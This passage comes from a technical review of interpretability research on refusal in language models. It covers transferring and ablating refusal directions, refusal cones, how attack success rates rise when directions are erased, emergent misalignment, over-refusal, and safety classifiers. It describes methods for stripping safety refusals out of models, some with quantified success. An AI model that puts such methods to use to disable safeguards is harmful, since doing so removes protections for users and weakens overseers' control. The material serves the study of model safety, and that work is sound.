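The difference in size between source and target had almost no effect on recovery. With the fuller map, the direction from Llama 3.2 1B steered Llama 3.1 70B with 101% recovery, and the direction from the 70B model steered the 1B model with 96%. Average recovery was 102% both within and across model families.

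Model size did matter for a harder judgement. Armstrong and colleagues also transferred a direction that separates right from wrong answers on ARC, a set of science questions. Larger source models tended to give better results (rank correlation 0.68). Every source with at least 2.6 billion parameters recovered at least 86% of the accuracy gain that the target model got from its own direction, while the two smaller sources recovered between −25% and 89%. So a 1-billion-parameter model's activations separate harmful from harmless requests well enough to steer a much larger model, but they separate right from wrong science answers less reliably.

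Ablation gave a similar result after a change in method. When Armstrong and colleagues ablated one carried direction throughout the target, recovery was 82%. They suspected that a direction measured at one depth fits the other layers poorly, so they repeated the test with a separate direction for each layer. Across nine targets, the models still refused an average of 9% of harmful requests after ablation with the carried directions, and 8% after ablation with their own.

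Despite that average, one small model showed a clear mismatch. Qwen2.5 1.5B still refused 40% of harmful requests with carried-over directions, but only 6% with its own. Qwen2.5 7B showed no such gap (2% and 0%).

### Why some transfers fail

Armstrong and colleagues attribute the differences between maps to the coverage of the data used to fit them. A regression can only fit variation in its data. School maths problems hardly vary in how harmful they are, so they provide little information about where to map the source model's refusal direction, and ridge regression shrinks the mapped direction towards zero.

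They measure this with a coverage score $c$ between 0 and 1, which is high when the map's prompts vary strongly along the source's direction. If the two models' activations are linearly related on those prompts, the angle $\theta$ between the expected carried direction and the target's own satisfies

$$\sin\theta \le \kappa\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

where $\kappa$ depends on the pair of models and is at least 1. The average coverage of refusal was 0.88 for the ordinary-question map and 0.97 once it included the 32 extra prompts. In the best case, with $\kappa = 1$, the bound on the angle falls from about 28 degrees to 14. For most pairs $\kappa$ will be larger and the bound looser.

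Coverage worked like a threshold. Maps with a coverage score of at least 0.95 recovered 99% of the refusal effect on average, while those below 0.8 recovered 4%. The linear assumption seems reasonable here, because nonlinear maps predicted the target's activations only slightly better.

Poor coverage in the map's data could explain some failures in other work. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) tried to transfer directions that control a model's output language from Gemma 2 9B to Gemma 2 2B. On the Bulgarian test, the smaller model's own direction succeeded 31% of the time and the transferred one 1%. Transfer worked better for languages more common in web text, which is consistent with the map's data containing too little of the rarer ones.

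Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, further trained four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on insecure code, after which they often put code into answers to unrelated questions. Subtracting a direction found in the same model reduced the number of these answers by 21 to 51 out of 115. Directions taken from another model also worked for six of the twelve model pairs, reducing the number by 13 to 46, but random directions of the same length did about as well.

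Coverage doesn't explain this, because a poor map would not make random directions effective. Syed suggests that the target models are sensitive to any disturbance in that part of their activations. Another possible reason is that the carried vectors, and the random ones Syed matched to them, were longer than the models' own. Syed tested a behaviour other than refusal, so the result doesn't contradict Armstrong and colleagues, but it shows why a transfer experiment without random controls is weak evidence.

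According to Armstrong and colleagues, Agarwal (2026) reported that steering transferred between different kinds of model got worse below about 1.7 billion parameters. Armstrong and colleagues found no such drop. Their two smallest targets, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, had recoveries of 97% and 102%. Agarwal's measure may also have been too coarse to settle the matter. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports win rates of 71.0% for transferred directions, 68.0% for the models' own directions and 65.7% for a baseline, and the difference between transferred and own directions was not statistically significant.

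The fitting method also affects whether refusal steering transfers. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) compared seven methods for transferring it to Qwen2.5 7B. For the same pair of models, the attack success rate ranged from 0.8% to 82.4% depending on the method. A failed transfer may therefore reflect the map more than the two models. Qwen2.5 7B was also the hardest target for Armstrong and colleagues' ordinary-question map, with a recovery of only 12%.

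A direction can transfer well between two models even if their activations don't match in general. *VERS* (2026) took a direction that shortens reasoning in the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 and transferred it to larger ones, where it worked at every size tested, up to 235 billion parameters. But translating the larger models' complete activations into the small model's space and back recovered only 33% to 39% of the variation, compared with 63% for the small model's own activations.

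### What a matching direction shows

The 102% recovery is less surprising than it looks, because the map's data include both harmful and harmless prompts. The regression is therefore fitted to data that reflect how the target's activations differ between the two groups. If the source also separates the groups, the best-fitting map will send the source's difference roughly onto the target's difference, which Armstrong and colleagues define as the target's refusal direction.

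High recovery therefore requires that both models separate harmful from harmless requests along some direction, and that the target's direction cause refusal. The models could separate the requests in quite different ways, for example based on alarming words in one model and on what the request would lead to in the other.

A model that rarely refuses can evidently supply a direction that makes other models refuse. Armstrong and colleagues left Mistral 7B out as a target because it refused only 9% of harmful requests, but they kept it as a source. With the largest set of harmful and harmless prompts in the map, every source, including Mistral, reached at least 67% recovery in every run. Mistral presumably works as a source because it separates harmful from harmless requests, even though it rarely refuses the harmful ones.

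The 54% recovery from ordinary questions is in some ways stronger evidence of a shared structure, because the map's data had no added harmful requests. A random source direction transferred with the same map had no effect. But average recovery ranged from 12% to 81% depending on the target, so this correspondence is much less reliable.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the mechanism of refusal corresponds across models. The target model's own direction, computed from the same 32 prompts, had a recovery of 97%, so they don't claim that transfer is a practical shortcut for finding refusal directions. Their conclusion holds if "mechanism" means that a difference between harmful and harmless requests drives refusal in each model, but it goes too far if the term also covers the steps that compute this difference, which they did not test.

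### Reading a refusal before the reply begins

The difference also appears similarly early in models of different sizes. In *Refusal Before Decoding*, Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes (classifiers that take a weighted sum of a model's activations) to predict whether the model should refuse a prompt. The probes used only the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

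The study tested three models with 3, 4 and 27 billion parameters on about 10,000 prompts. To stop the probes from relying on writing style, it used another model to rewrite harmful requests in the style of harmless ones, and harmless requests in the style of harmful ones. It also kept similar prompts from appearing in both the training and test data.

| Model | Layers | Accuracy after first layer | First layer with 99% accuracy |
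|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 88.9% | 10 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 36 | 89.0% | 17 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 64 | 88.2% | 21 |

All three models passed 99% accuracy before the halfway point, with no clear trend with model size. The high accuracy after a single layer suggests that much of the difference is visible in the words alone.

The probes may detect whether a request is harmful more than whether the model will refuse it. Collu and colleagues labelled prompts by the set they came from, after filtering the sets with other models, and not by how each tested model responded. They note that models differ in what they refuse, so a particular model might answer a prompt labelled "refuse". Qwen3Guard is a special case because its developers built it to classify text for safety, not to chat. A probe can also detect information that the model never uses.

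In a study of political censorship, *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) reports that probes could identify politically sensitive prompts with 94% to 99% accuracy in four models, even on topics left out of the probes' training. Yet the models responded to these prompts very differently. Qwen2.5 7B produced propaganda 94% of the time, GLM-4 9B mostly gave accurate answers, and Phi-4-mini was usually evasive. None of them mainly refused. Detecting a category in a model's activations is therefore little help in predicting how the model will respond to it.

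### Different components in different models

Frank also looked for the components that turn detection into refusal. A model has hundreds or thousands of attention heads, with several in each layer. They move information from earlier tokens to later ones and write the result to the residual stream.

Frank looked for the attention heads that matter for refusal by pairing sensitive prompts with harmless prompts of the same form and swapping one head's output between them. If a head's output from the harmless prompt made a normal answer to the sensitive prompt more likely, that head carried information relevant to refusal. In Qwen3 8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma 2 2B, Frank identified a "gate" head that helps start the refusal process. Silencing the gate weakened the contributions of most of the later heads that Frank tested (five of six in Qwen, three of five in Phi and two of three in Gemma).

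The three models therefore follow roughly the same order of events, but their gates are in different places, and no gate controls refusal alone. In a test on Phi-4-mini with human raters, the model refused 33 of 33 requests normally and 32 of 33 with its gate disrupted. Disrupting ten heads in several layers reduced the number of refusals to 8. In Gemma, even a larger intervention changed only one refusal out of 30.

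Four pairs of small and large models allow a comparison by size. For each model, the table shows the relative depth of the leading candidate for the gate and the largest effect of disrupting any single head. Frank measured this effect as the change in the per-token log-probability of a normal answer.

| Pair | Depth of candidate | Largest single-head effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 9B | 50%, 90% | 1.015, 0.129 |
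| Qwen3 8B, 32B | 47%, 88% | 0.137, 0.105 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B), Phi-4 (14B) | 33%, 79% | 1.422, 0.083 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 72B | 89%, 99% | 0.906, 0.016 |

In every pair, the larger model's candidate is deeper and its strongest head has less effect. The smaller effect may partly reflect the number of heads, since each head can do less of the same work when there are more of them.

The depth figures can change with the method used to choose candidates. In Llama 3.3 70B, one method pointed to a head in layer 77 of 80 and another to a head in layer 26. Frank did not check whether the pattern across pairs would hold with a different method, and does not claim that the heads in a small model have counterparts in a large one.

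Steering experiments don't show refusal moving consistently deeper with size either. When Armstrong and colleagues added each model's own refusal direction a quarter of the way through its layers, the highest refusal rate on harmless requests was 5% in Gemma 2 2B, 56% in the 9-billion-parameter model and 100% in the 27-billion one. The larger Gemma models therefore responded to steering at an earlier stage. In Qwen2.5, the larger model responded later. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models responded halfway through, but the 72-billion one did not respond until three quarters of the way. The depth at which steering works may not be where refusal normally arises, but the Gemma result doesn't fit a simple rule that larger models refuse later.

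Model family seems to matter too. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) examined a direction shared by refusals due to harm and refusals due to missing knowledge. The attention heads that contributed most to it were in the last fifth of the layers in the Llama and Qwen models, but spread through the early and middle layers in the Gemma model. In all three models, silencing the top five heads weakened the direction more than silencing random heads did. Similar refusal directions can therefore depend on heads at different depths.

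## Is refusal more complex inside larger models?

Refusal may be more complex inside larger models, but the evidence is thin and comes almost entirely from Qwen models. Larger Qwen2.5 models seem to contain more directions that control refusal, and erasing one direction in the larger Qwen3 models leaves most refusals in place. Neither result shows that a larger model has a richer concept of what to refuse. Small models from different developers also differ from one another about as much as small and large Qwen3 models do.

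### From one direction to a cone

Difference-in-means returns only one vector for each layer and token position, so Arditi and colleagues could have missed other directions that also control refusal.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for others by gradient descent. This method starts from a random vector and changes it in small steps to reduce a score called the loss. Their loss has three parts:

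- **Removal:** with the direction erased, the model should answer harmful requests that it normally refuses.
- **Addition:** with the direction added, the model should refuse harmless requests.
- **Unchanged harmless behaviour:** with the direction erased, the model should reply to harmless requests as it did before.

The total is a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{1}\mathcal{L}_{\text{removal}} + \lambda_{2}\mathcal{L}_{\text{addition}} + \lambda_{3}\mathcal{L}_{\text{unchanged}}$$

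The first two terms fall as the model gives the intended reply a higher probability. The third measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved on harmless requests. A vector with a low total therefore controls refusal in both directions with few side effects.

The same search can look for a whole region of such vectors, called a refusal cone. It consists of every mixture of $n$ perpendicular basis vectors $b_1, \dots, b_n$ with non-negative weights:

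$$\left\{ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \right\} \text{ without the zero vector}$$

If the two basis vectors point north and east, the cone contains north-east and every other direction between them, but not south-west. Negative weights are excluded because a vector pointing the opposite way would weaken refusal. The search adjusts all the basis vectors together and computes the loss on both the basis vectors and random mixtures of them, so that the whole cone controls refusal.

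Wollschläger and colleagues tested each cone by drawing 256 random directions from it and measuring the attack success rate with each direction erased. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families.

Wollschläger and colleagues then compared Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, up to 14 billion parameters. At every size, the worst directions in the cone became less effective as the cone gained dimensions, but the decline was faster in smaller models. They conclude that larger models "appear to support" cones of higher dimension. The caution is warranted because cones don't stop working at a sharp point, so the dimension a model supports depends on how much decline one accepts. Failing to find a better cone also doesn't prove that none exists.

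They suggest the cause is the width of the residual stream, which has 1,536 dimensions in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter model. A wider stream has room for more perpendicular directions.

### What width alone could explain

A cone can exist even if refusal depends on only one direction. Call that direction $d$, and suppose that later layers ignore everything else about a vector added to the residual stream. Any vector that points partly along $d$ will then cause refusals if it is long enough. For perpendicular vectors of length 1, geometry limits how closely they can all align with $d$:

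$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (b_i^{\top} d)^2 \le 1$$

Five vectors can therefore each have a component of $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$ along $d$. Every mixture of them with non-negative weights, scaled to length 1, has a component at least that large. So a model with only one refusal direction can still have a five-dimensional cone in which every vector can induce refusal, at up to 2.2 times the strength that $d$ would need.

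This simple picture also predicts that the basis vectors will be the weakest part of the cone and will get weaker as dimensions are added, since $1/\sqrt{n}$ shrinks. Wollschläger and colleagues observed both effects.

Five perpendicular vectors fit easily into 1,536 dimensions, so a lack of room can't be what limits the smaller model. Width could matter in another way, through the number of directions that later layers ignore. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, set out the argument. For a small steering vector $v$ added with strength $\alpha$, the change in the model's output scores is approximately

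$$\Delta o \approx \alpha J v$$

where the matrix $J$ describes how the output responds to changes in the activations. If $v_0$ is a direction that later layers ignore, then $Jv_0 = 0$, and $v + v_0$ has the same effect as $v$. The number of ignored dimensions is the width of the residual stream minus the rank of $J$, which is the number of dimensions that do affect the output. If both Qwen2.5 models responded to equally many dimensions, the larger one would ignore 3,584 more. It would then have many more vectors with the same effect on refusal, and no additional concept behind them.

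Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, using traits such as formality and politeness. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector made little difference to the replies. Two methods of finding a vector for the same trait also produced vectors with very different directions but similar effects. In one case the two vectors pointed in largely opposite directions, which suggests that the steering may have been too weak to do much. The study didn't test refusal, so its mathematical argument is more useful here than its experiments.

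However, a single refusal direction does not easily explain the effects of ablation. If a harmful request's activation extends only along $d$, erasing a vector with a component of 0.45 along $d$ removes only about 20% of that activation ($0.45^2 \approx 0.2$), yet erasing a direction from a refusal cone often removes the refusal altogether. The activation may also extend along the rest of the erased vector, which can make the subtraction larger, or refusal may involve more than one direction.

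### Looking for separate mechanisms

Perpendicular directions can affect each other. Erasing one leaves the component along the other unchanged at that layer, but later layers can mix the two. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, and erasing either one weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore searched for directions that meet a stricter condition they call representational independence, which requires that erasing one direction not change how strongly the other appears at any layer. They found several, and each removed more refusals than a random vector did, although the later ones removed fewer than the earlier ones. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing several at once removed more refusals than erasing one, and erasing four or more worked better than erasing the difference-in-means direction. Erasing several difference-in-means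 directions from different layers brought no such gain.

This is better evidence for multiple mechanisms than the cones are. If five mechanisms could each trigger refusal alone, erasing one would leave the other four working, yet erasing a single direction from a cone can be enough to stop refusal. The independent directions behave more like separate contributions that add up, but the search trained all of them towards the same target replies, which may have kept it from finding fully distinct mechanisms. The combined effect appeared in a model with 2 billion parameters, so refusal can have several parts even in a small model.

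### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models refuse for many reasons besides harm. They may lack an ability, such as seeing an image, or the request may be too vague to answer. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B (*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, 2026).

In Gemma, the directions were clearly different. Most pairs had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are perpendicular. The directions for refusals over safety or content policy were more similar to one another than to those for refusals over missing abilities or vague requests.

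Steering along each of these directions nevertheless had nearly the same effect. Joad and colleagues used 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that each model normally refused half of each kind. With steering, refusals of harmful prompts rose to at least 88% in 31 of the 33 combinations of model and direction. Refusals of harmless prompts rose about as much, so steering changed the models' threshold for refusing rather than their sensitivity to harm.

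Any two directions will look alike when their rates are near 100%, so those final rates are weak evidence that the directions do the same thing. At lower strengths, where the results are more informative, refusal and over-refusal also rose together for every category, though somewhat more slowly for most of the categories unrelated to safety. The wording of the replies differed between directions. A direction from requests that treat the model as a person led to replies about not being human, while one from incomplete requests led to short expressions of confusion.

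To explain this, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on Gemma and Llama. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of features from a list of many thousands. It is trained to rebuild the activation accurately while using only a few features at a time. Each feature has its own direction in the residual stream, and researchers can often tell what it represents from the texts that activate it.

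For each category, they ranked the features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones:

$$\Delta_j = f_j(\text{harmful, refused}) - f_j(\text{harmless, answered})$$

Here $f_j$ is the share of prompts on which feature $j$ is active. A small core of high-ranking features recurred across the categories, while a long tail of features was specific to one or a few of them. The core features responded to things like prohibited content, and those in the tail responded to particular subjects or styles of refusal. Adding the average direction of a category's top ten features also caused refusals, while randomly chosen features had a much weaker effect.

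A shared core would account for the cosine similarities as well. Suppose each category's direction is an equal mixture of the core direction $c$ and a direction $s_i$ of its own, with all of these perpendicular:

$$u_i = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}}\,c + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}}\,s_i$$

Any two such directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, in the middle of the observed range. Steering along either one pushes the model along $c$, which causes the refusal, while $s_i$ affects how the model words it.

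Ablation again shows more structure than steering does. Erasing the safety direction removed most safety refusals, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the prompts in the categories unrelated to safety. Erasing a direction computed from all 11 categories stopped 70% to 87% of refusals, more than erasing any single category's direction did in the same model. The categories therefore share a large component, but each category's direction captures only part of it.

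Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, also found that the answer depends on the reason for refusing. They define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that can reliably both cause and suppress it, where adding more directions helps little. Refusal of harmful requests needed only one direction in both Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, and different methods of finding that direction often worked about equally well.

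When the prompt instead told the model to refuse everything, ablating five directions had little effect in Llama, and in Qwen it reduced refusals but also damaged the text. Refusal of harmless requests, or over-refusal, may also be spread across more directions than refusal of harmful ones. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that it takes more directions to account for 80% of the variation in a model's activations during over-refusal.

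None of these studies tests the effect of scale. Joad and colleagues studied models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters and make no claim about models above 70 billion, where they think refusal could work differently because of richer or more redundant internal mechanisms.

### One, three and five directions

"Multi-dimensional refusal" could describe two different mechanisms. In a refusal cone, any one direction is enough to remove refusal, so a higher-dimensional cone gives an attacker more ways to remove it. Refusal could also be spread over several directions that an attacker has to target together, which makes it harder to remove.

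Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, tested for the second kind of complexity. He trained a classifier to separate harmful from harmless requests by their activations, and extracted the directions along which its output changed fastest. He then erased one, three or five of them and measured the attack success rate on plain harmful requests:

| Model | Unedited | One direction | Three directions | Five directions |
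|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 6% | 17% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% | 77% | 75% | 96% |

In Qwen3, erasing one direction worked less well at each larger size. The scoring can't explain the trend, because an attack counted as successful only if the reply contained harmful information, which larger models should be better at providing. The trend also isn't specific to Winninger's method, since difference-in-means, the cone search and a method based on clusters of topics also did poorly with one direction at 8 billion parameters, with success rates of 2% to 23%.

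Size doesn't easily explain the last row of the table. Erasing one direction had a success rate of 77% in Qwen2.5 7B but 20% in Qwen3 8B, which is only slightly larger. Arditi and colleagues had also removed most refusals from the original Qwen 72B by erasing one direction. Qwen3 models can write out their reasoning before answering, which may matter more than their size. All four Qwen3 models in the table were distilled from larger models, so the use of distillation can't explain the differences among them.

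Several other details make it hard to read the table as a count of refusal directions:

- In Qwen3 1.7B, erasing random directions raised the success rate from 22% to 45%, so part of the effect there comes from disturbing the model. At 8 and 14 billion parameters, erasing up to ten random directions changed nothing.
- Five directions barely affected the 14-billion-parameter model. Its refusals may depend on many more directions, or the method may not have found the right ones.
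- When Winninger added the directions to Qwen3 8B one at a time, the first caused refusals, the second did so on some prompts but soon led to nonsense, and the rest had little or no effect. By Wollschläger and colleagues' definition, most of them are not refusal directions at all.

Winninger describes measurement as the study's main problem, since changing the judge's instructions can change its scores. Young (2026) points out in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* that a model might also keep refusing because its later layers compensate for what was erased. A larger model could compensate better even if it represented refusal along one direction, so counting erased directions would not show whether its refusal is more complex.

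### Small models vary too

If the number of directions grew mainly with size, the smallest chat models should all resemble one another. They did not in *Refusal Structure Across Models*, one researcher's exploratory write-up of tests on seven models. For each model, the researcher erased the most effective single direction and had a language model rate how fully the replies complied with harmful requests:

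| Model | Highest compliance with one direction erased |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | about 96% |
| Qwen 1.8B | about 90% |
| Gemma 2B | about 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 80% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | about 39% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | about 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | about 15% |

One direction was enough in Qwen3 1.7B but not in Llama 3.2 1B. Among the Llama models, the largest depends most on a single direction, which is the reverse of the trend in Qwen3. These are informal tests with a noisy judge, but a 75-point gap between two models of similar size is too wide to be explained by noise in the ratings.

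The write-up suggests that refusal in the two small Llama models occupies a low-dimensional subspace. A simpler possibility is that a model uses one direction at each layer but the direction changes between layers, so the model could still refuse after any one fixed direction is removed. In Llama 3.2 1B, the best direction kept changing from layer to layer, while in Llama 3.1 8B it stayed nearly the same through the later layers. Armstrong and colleagues' ablations worked better with a separate direction for each layer, which would fit this explanation.

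Training data offers another explanation for differences between models of the same size. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied OLMo 2 1B and measured how widely its refusals spread across directions. The measure, called stable rank, divides the total squared variation in a set of activations $M$ by the amount along the strongest direction:

$$\text{sr}(M) = \frac{\lVert M \rVert_F^2}{\lVert M \rVert_2^2}$$

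Stable rank equals 1 if all the activations lie along one line, and 3 if they spread evenly over three directions. The chat model's refusals had stable ranks of about 1 to 3, though its residual stream has 2,048 dimensions.

Labunets suspected that repetitive refusals were the cause. If every refusal in the training data starts with the same word, each example pushes the model's activations in a similar direction. To test this, he taught copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first words. He compared the copies when each first reached a refusal rate of at least 60%.

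Training on refusals with more varied openings gave a higher stable rank, and erasing a single direction removed fewer refusals. The model's size stayed the same, so training data alone can change how many directions refusal occupies. The experiment used one small model and artificial refusals, and Labunets didn't test whether erasing several directions would remove the remaining refusals. Still, if a developer trained its larger models on more varied refusals, refusal in those models could be more complex for reasons unrelated to their width.

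### Comparisons across many models

*Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) compared how easily refusal could be removed from 24 open models with 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The type of safety training and the model's architecture predicted susceptibility better than size did. The study can't separate the effect of training from the effects of the developer's other choices, because most of the training methods in the sample belong to a single developer. The researchers work at Cracken AI, an offensive-security company that wants models to refuse fewer cybersecurity requests.

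Young compared an older and a newer release in each of five pairs of open models. Whether the newer model was more resistant to refusal removal depended on the pair and the method. Four of the pairs match models of roughly similar size, from 22 to 32 billion parameters, so they are better evidence about changes in training and architecture than about scale.

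## Do small models refuse because they understand less?

Small models recognise some kinds of harm less well than large ones, but this only partly explains how they refuse. With enough training, a classifier of 0.6 billion parameters can spot plainly harmful English requests nearly as well as one of 8 billion. Larger models do better on implied hostility and in less common languages, but alarming words affect them at least as much as they affect small models. When small models don't know the answer to a question, they often make one up instead of refusing.

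A small chatbot that declines to explain how to poison a neighbour's dog may have identified the request as harmful. It may instead have reacted to the word "poison", in which case it might also decline to say which houseplants are poisonous to cats. Or it may lack information about the subject, and would also decline an equally obscure harmless question. The refusal rate on harmful prompts is the same in each case, so researchers also need to test harmless prompts, some with alarming words and some that the model can't answer.

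### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory distinguishes between a model's sensitivity, which is how well it tells harmful prompts from harmless ones, and its threshold, which determines how readily it refuses. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard account, in which an observer responds whenever the evidence passes a threshold. For refusal, the evidence is whatever in a prompt suggests harm. Harmful prompts usually contain more of it than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap.

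Let $H$ be the refusal rate on harmful prompts and $F$ the refusal rate on harmless ones. The function $z$ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.95)$ is about 1.645. Then

$$\text{sensitivity} = z(H) - z(F)$$

$$\text{threshold} = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

Sensitivity is the distance between the average evidence in harmful prompts and in harmless ones. The threshold is measured from the midpoint between those averages. A model with a threshold of zero wrongly refuses harmless prompts as often as it wrongly accepts harmful ones, and a model with a threshold below zero leans towards refusing.

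Take two invented models that each refuse 95% of harmful prompts. Model A refuses 2% of harmless prompts and Model B refuses 40%:

$$\text{A: } 1.645 - (-2.054) \approx 3.7 \qquad \text{B: } 1.645 - (-0.253) \approx 1.9$$

Model A's threshold is about 0.2 and Model B's is about −0.7. The two models would score the same on a test with only harmful prompts, but Model B reaches 95% by refusing on much weaker evidence. If its developer raised the threshold until it refused 2% of harmless prompts, Model B would refuse 44% of the harmful ones.

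These formulas assume that the evidence in both groups follows bell curves of equal width. They also break down at refusal rates of 0% and 100%, where $z$ is infinite, so researchers usually add half a refusal to the count and one prompt to the total. A model that refuses every harmful prompt then has a $z(H)$ of 2.6 if there were 100 prompts and 3.3 if there were 1,000. For models with perfect scores, sensitivity therefore depends partly on the number of prompts.

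In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) found that the threshold can move while sensitivity hardly changes. They gave 13 models the same requests under system prompts with different priorities. The average threshold was 0.55 when the system prompt asked for direct answers and 0.30 when it asked for refusals, and it shifted in the same direction in every model. More detailed instructions lowered the threshold from 0.51 to 0.36, while sensitivity stayed at about 2.4. Both measures varied much more between models than between prompts, but the models came from several developers and generations, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of size.

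Gupta and Tanwisuth caution that sensitivity calculated from refusals only indirectly measures how well a model recognises harm. If a model recognises a harmful request and offers a safe alternative, its response counts as a non-refusal and lowers its score.

### Applying the measures to models of different sizes

The same calculation helps explain Si and colleagues' results, in which pretrained models of different sizes learned from the same 200 refusals. The table covers the four families in which no model scored 0% or 100%, and it counts any unanswered harmful prompt as a refusal.

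| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 2B, 7B | 1.7, 2.4 | −0.4, −0.8 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B | 1.5, 2.1 | −0.2, −0.7 |
| Llama 3 | 8B, 70B | 1.9, 1.9 | −1.1, −1.4 |
| Falcon | 7B, 40B | 1.9, 1.7 | −0.7, −1.5 |

The 2-billion-parameter Gemma models were worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones than the larger Gemma models. From 7 or 8 billion parameters upwards, this ability did not improve with size. The amount of evidence of harm it took to trigger a refusal fell with size in all four families, and this was the main reason the largest models refused more.

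These figures are rough. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different test sets, which affects the absolute values more than the comparison between model sizes. The figures are also sensitive to small changes near 100%, as log-odds are, so one or two prompts could easily account for the small differences for Llama 3 and Falcon.

### A bias that looked like robustness

A low threshold can make a small model look more robust than it is. In *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked three Qwen3.5 models to label social media posts as hateful or normal. On one dataset, accuracy rose from 64.8% at 2 billion parameters to 74.5% at 4 billion and 78.8% at 9 billion.

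The researchers then told each model that a human reviewer disagreed with its label, and gave a misleading argument for the wrong label. The smallest model was now the most accurate, at 42.6%, compared with 24.3% and 19.6% for the larger two.

However, the smallest model labelled 80% of the hateful posts correctly but only 5% of the normal ones, because it called nearly everything hateful. Half of the posts were hateful, so always answering "hateful" would have scored 50% and beaten all three models.

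The threshold also matters without misleading feedback. On a second dataset, which emphasises implied hate, Lu and colleagues measured an accuracy of 71.7% for Gemma 4 E4B and 64.7% for Qwen3 8B:

| Model | Hateful posts labelled hateful | Normal posts labelled hateful | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 72.8% | 29.5% | 1.15 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3 8B | 93.6% | 64.2% | 1.16 | −0.94 |

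The two models were equally good at telling hateful posts from normal ones. The seven-point gap in accuracy comes entirely from Qwen's lower threshold. Labelling posts is a different task from refusing requests, but a gap in refusal rates can also come from a difference in threshold rather than in understanding.

### How large must a model be to recognise harm?

Safety classifiers, also called guard models, are good for studying recognition because they are built only to classify text as harmful or not. The Qwen team (2025) built Qwen3Guard, a series of these classifiers with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using a dataset of 1.19 million examples. The F1 scores below, out of 100, combine the share of harmful prompts that a classifier catches with the share of its warnings that are correct.

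| Prompts | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, average of seven test sets | 88.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 |
| HarmBench | 98.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Aegis | 90.8 | 90.8 | 91.4 |
| ToxicChat | 77.7 | 82.8 | 82.8 |
| Chinese, average of three test sets | 80.8 | 84.6 | 85.1 |
| RTP-LX, English | 90.2 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| RTP-LX, Arabic | 75.7 | 84.8 | 88.4 |
| RTP-LX, 30 less common languages | 72.2 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

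HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100. The Aegis result is more informative because that set also contains harmless text. The smallest classifier scored within a point of the largest on it. ToxicChat, a collection of real messages to a chatbot, was harder for all three classifiers, and the one with 4 billion parameters scored five points higher than the one with 0.6 billion.

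Model size helped most outside English. On RTP-LX, a multilingual test, the largest classifier beat the smallest by 2 points in English and by almost 13 in Arabic. Small models probably understand less Arabic, which may explain the larger gap more than a difference in their ability to recognize harm.

Whether larger classifiers look better can also depend on the threshold. Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label for borderline text, which users can treat as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode), and the table uses whichever mode scored better on each test set. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports both modes in a separate multilingual comparison, where the same classifiers' scores rose with size in loose mode (82.6, 86.8 and 87.1) but fell slightly in strict mode (79.9, 79.6 and 78.9).

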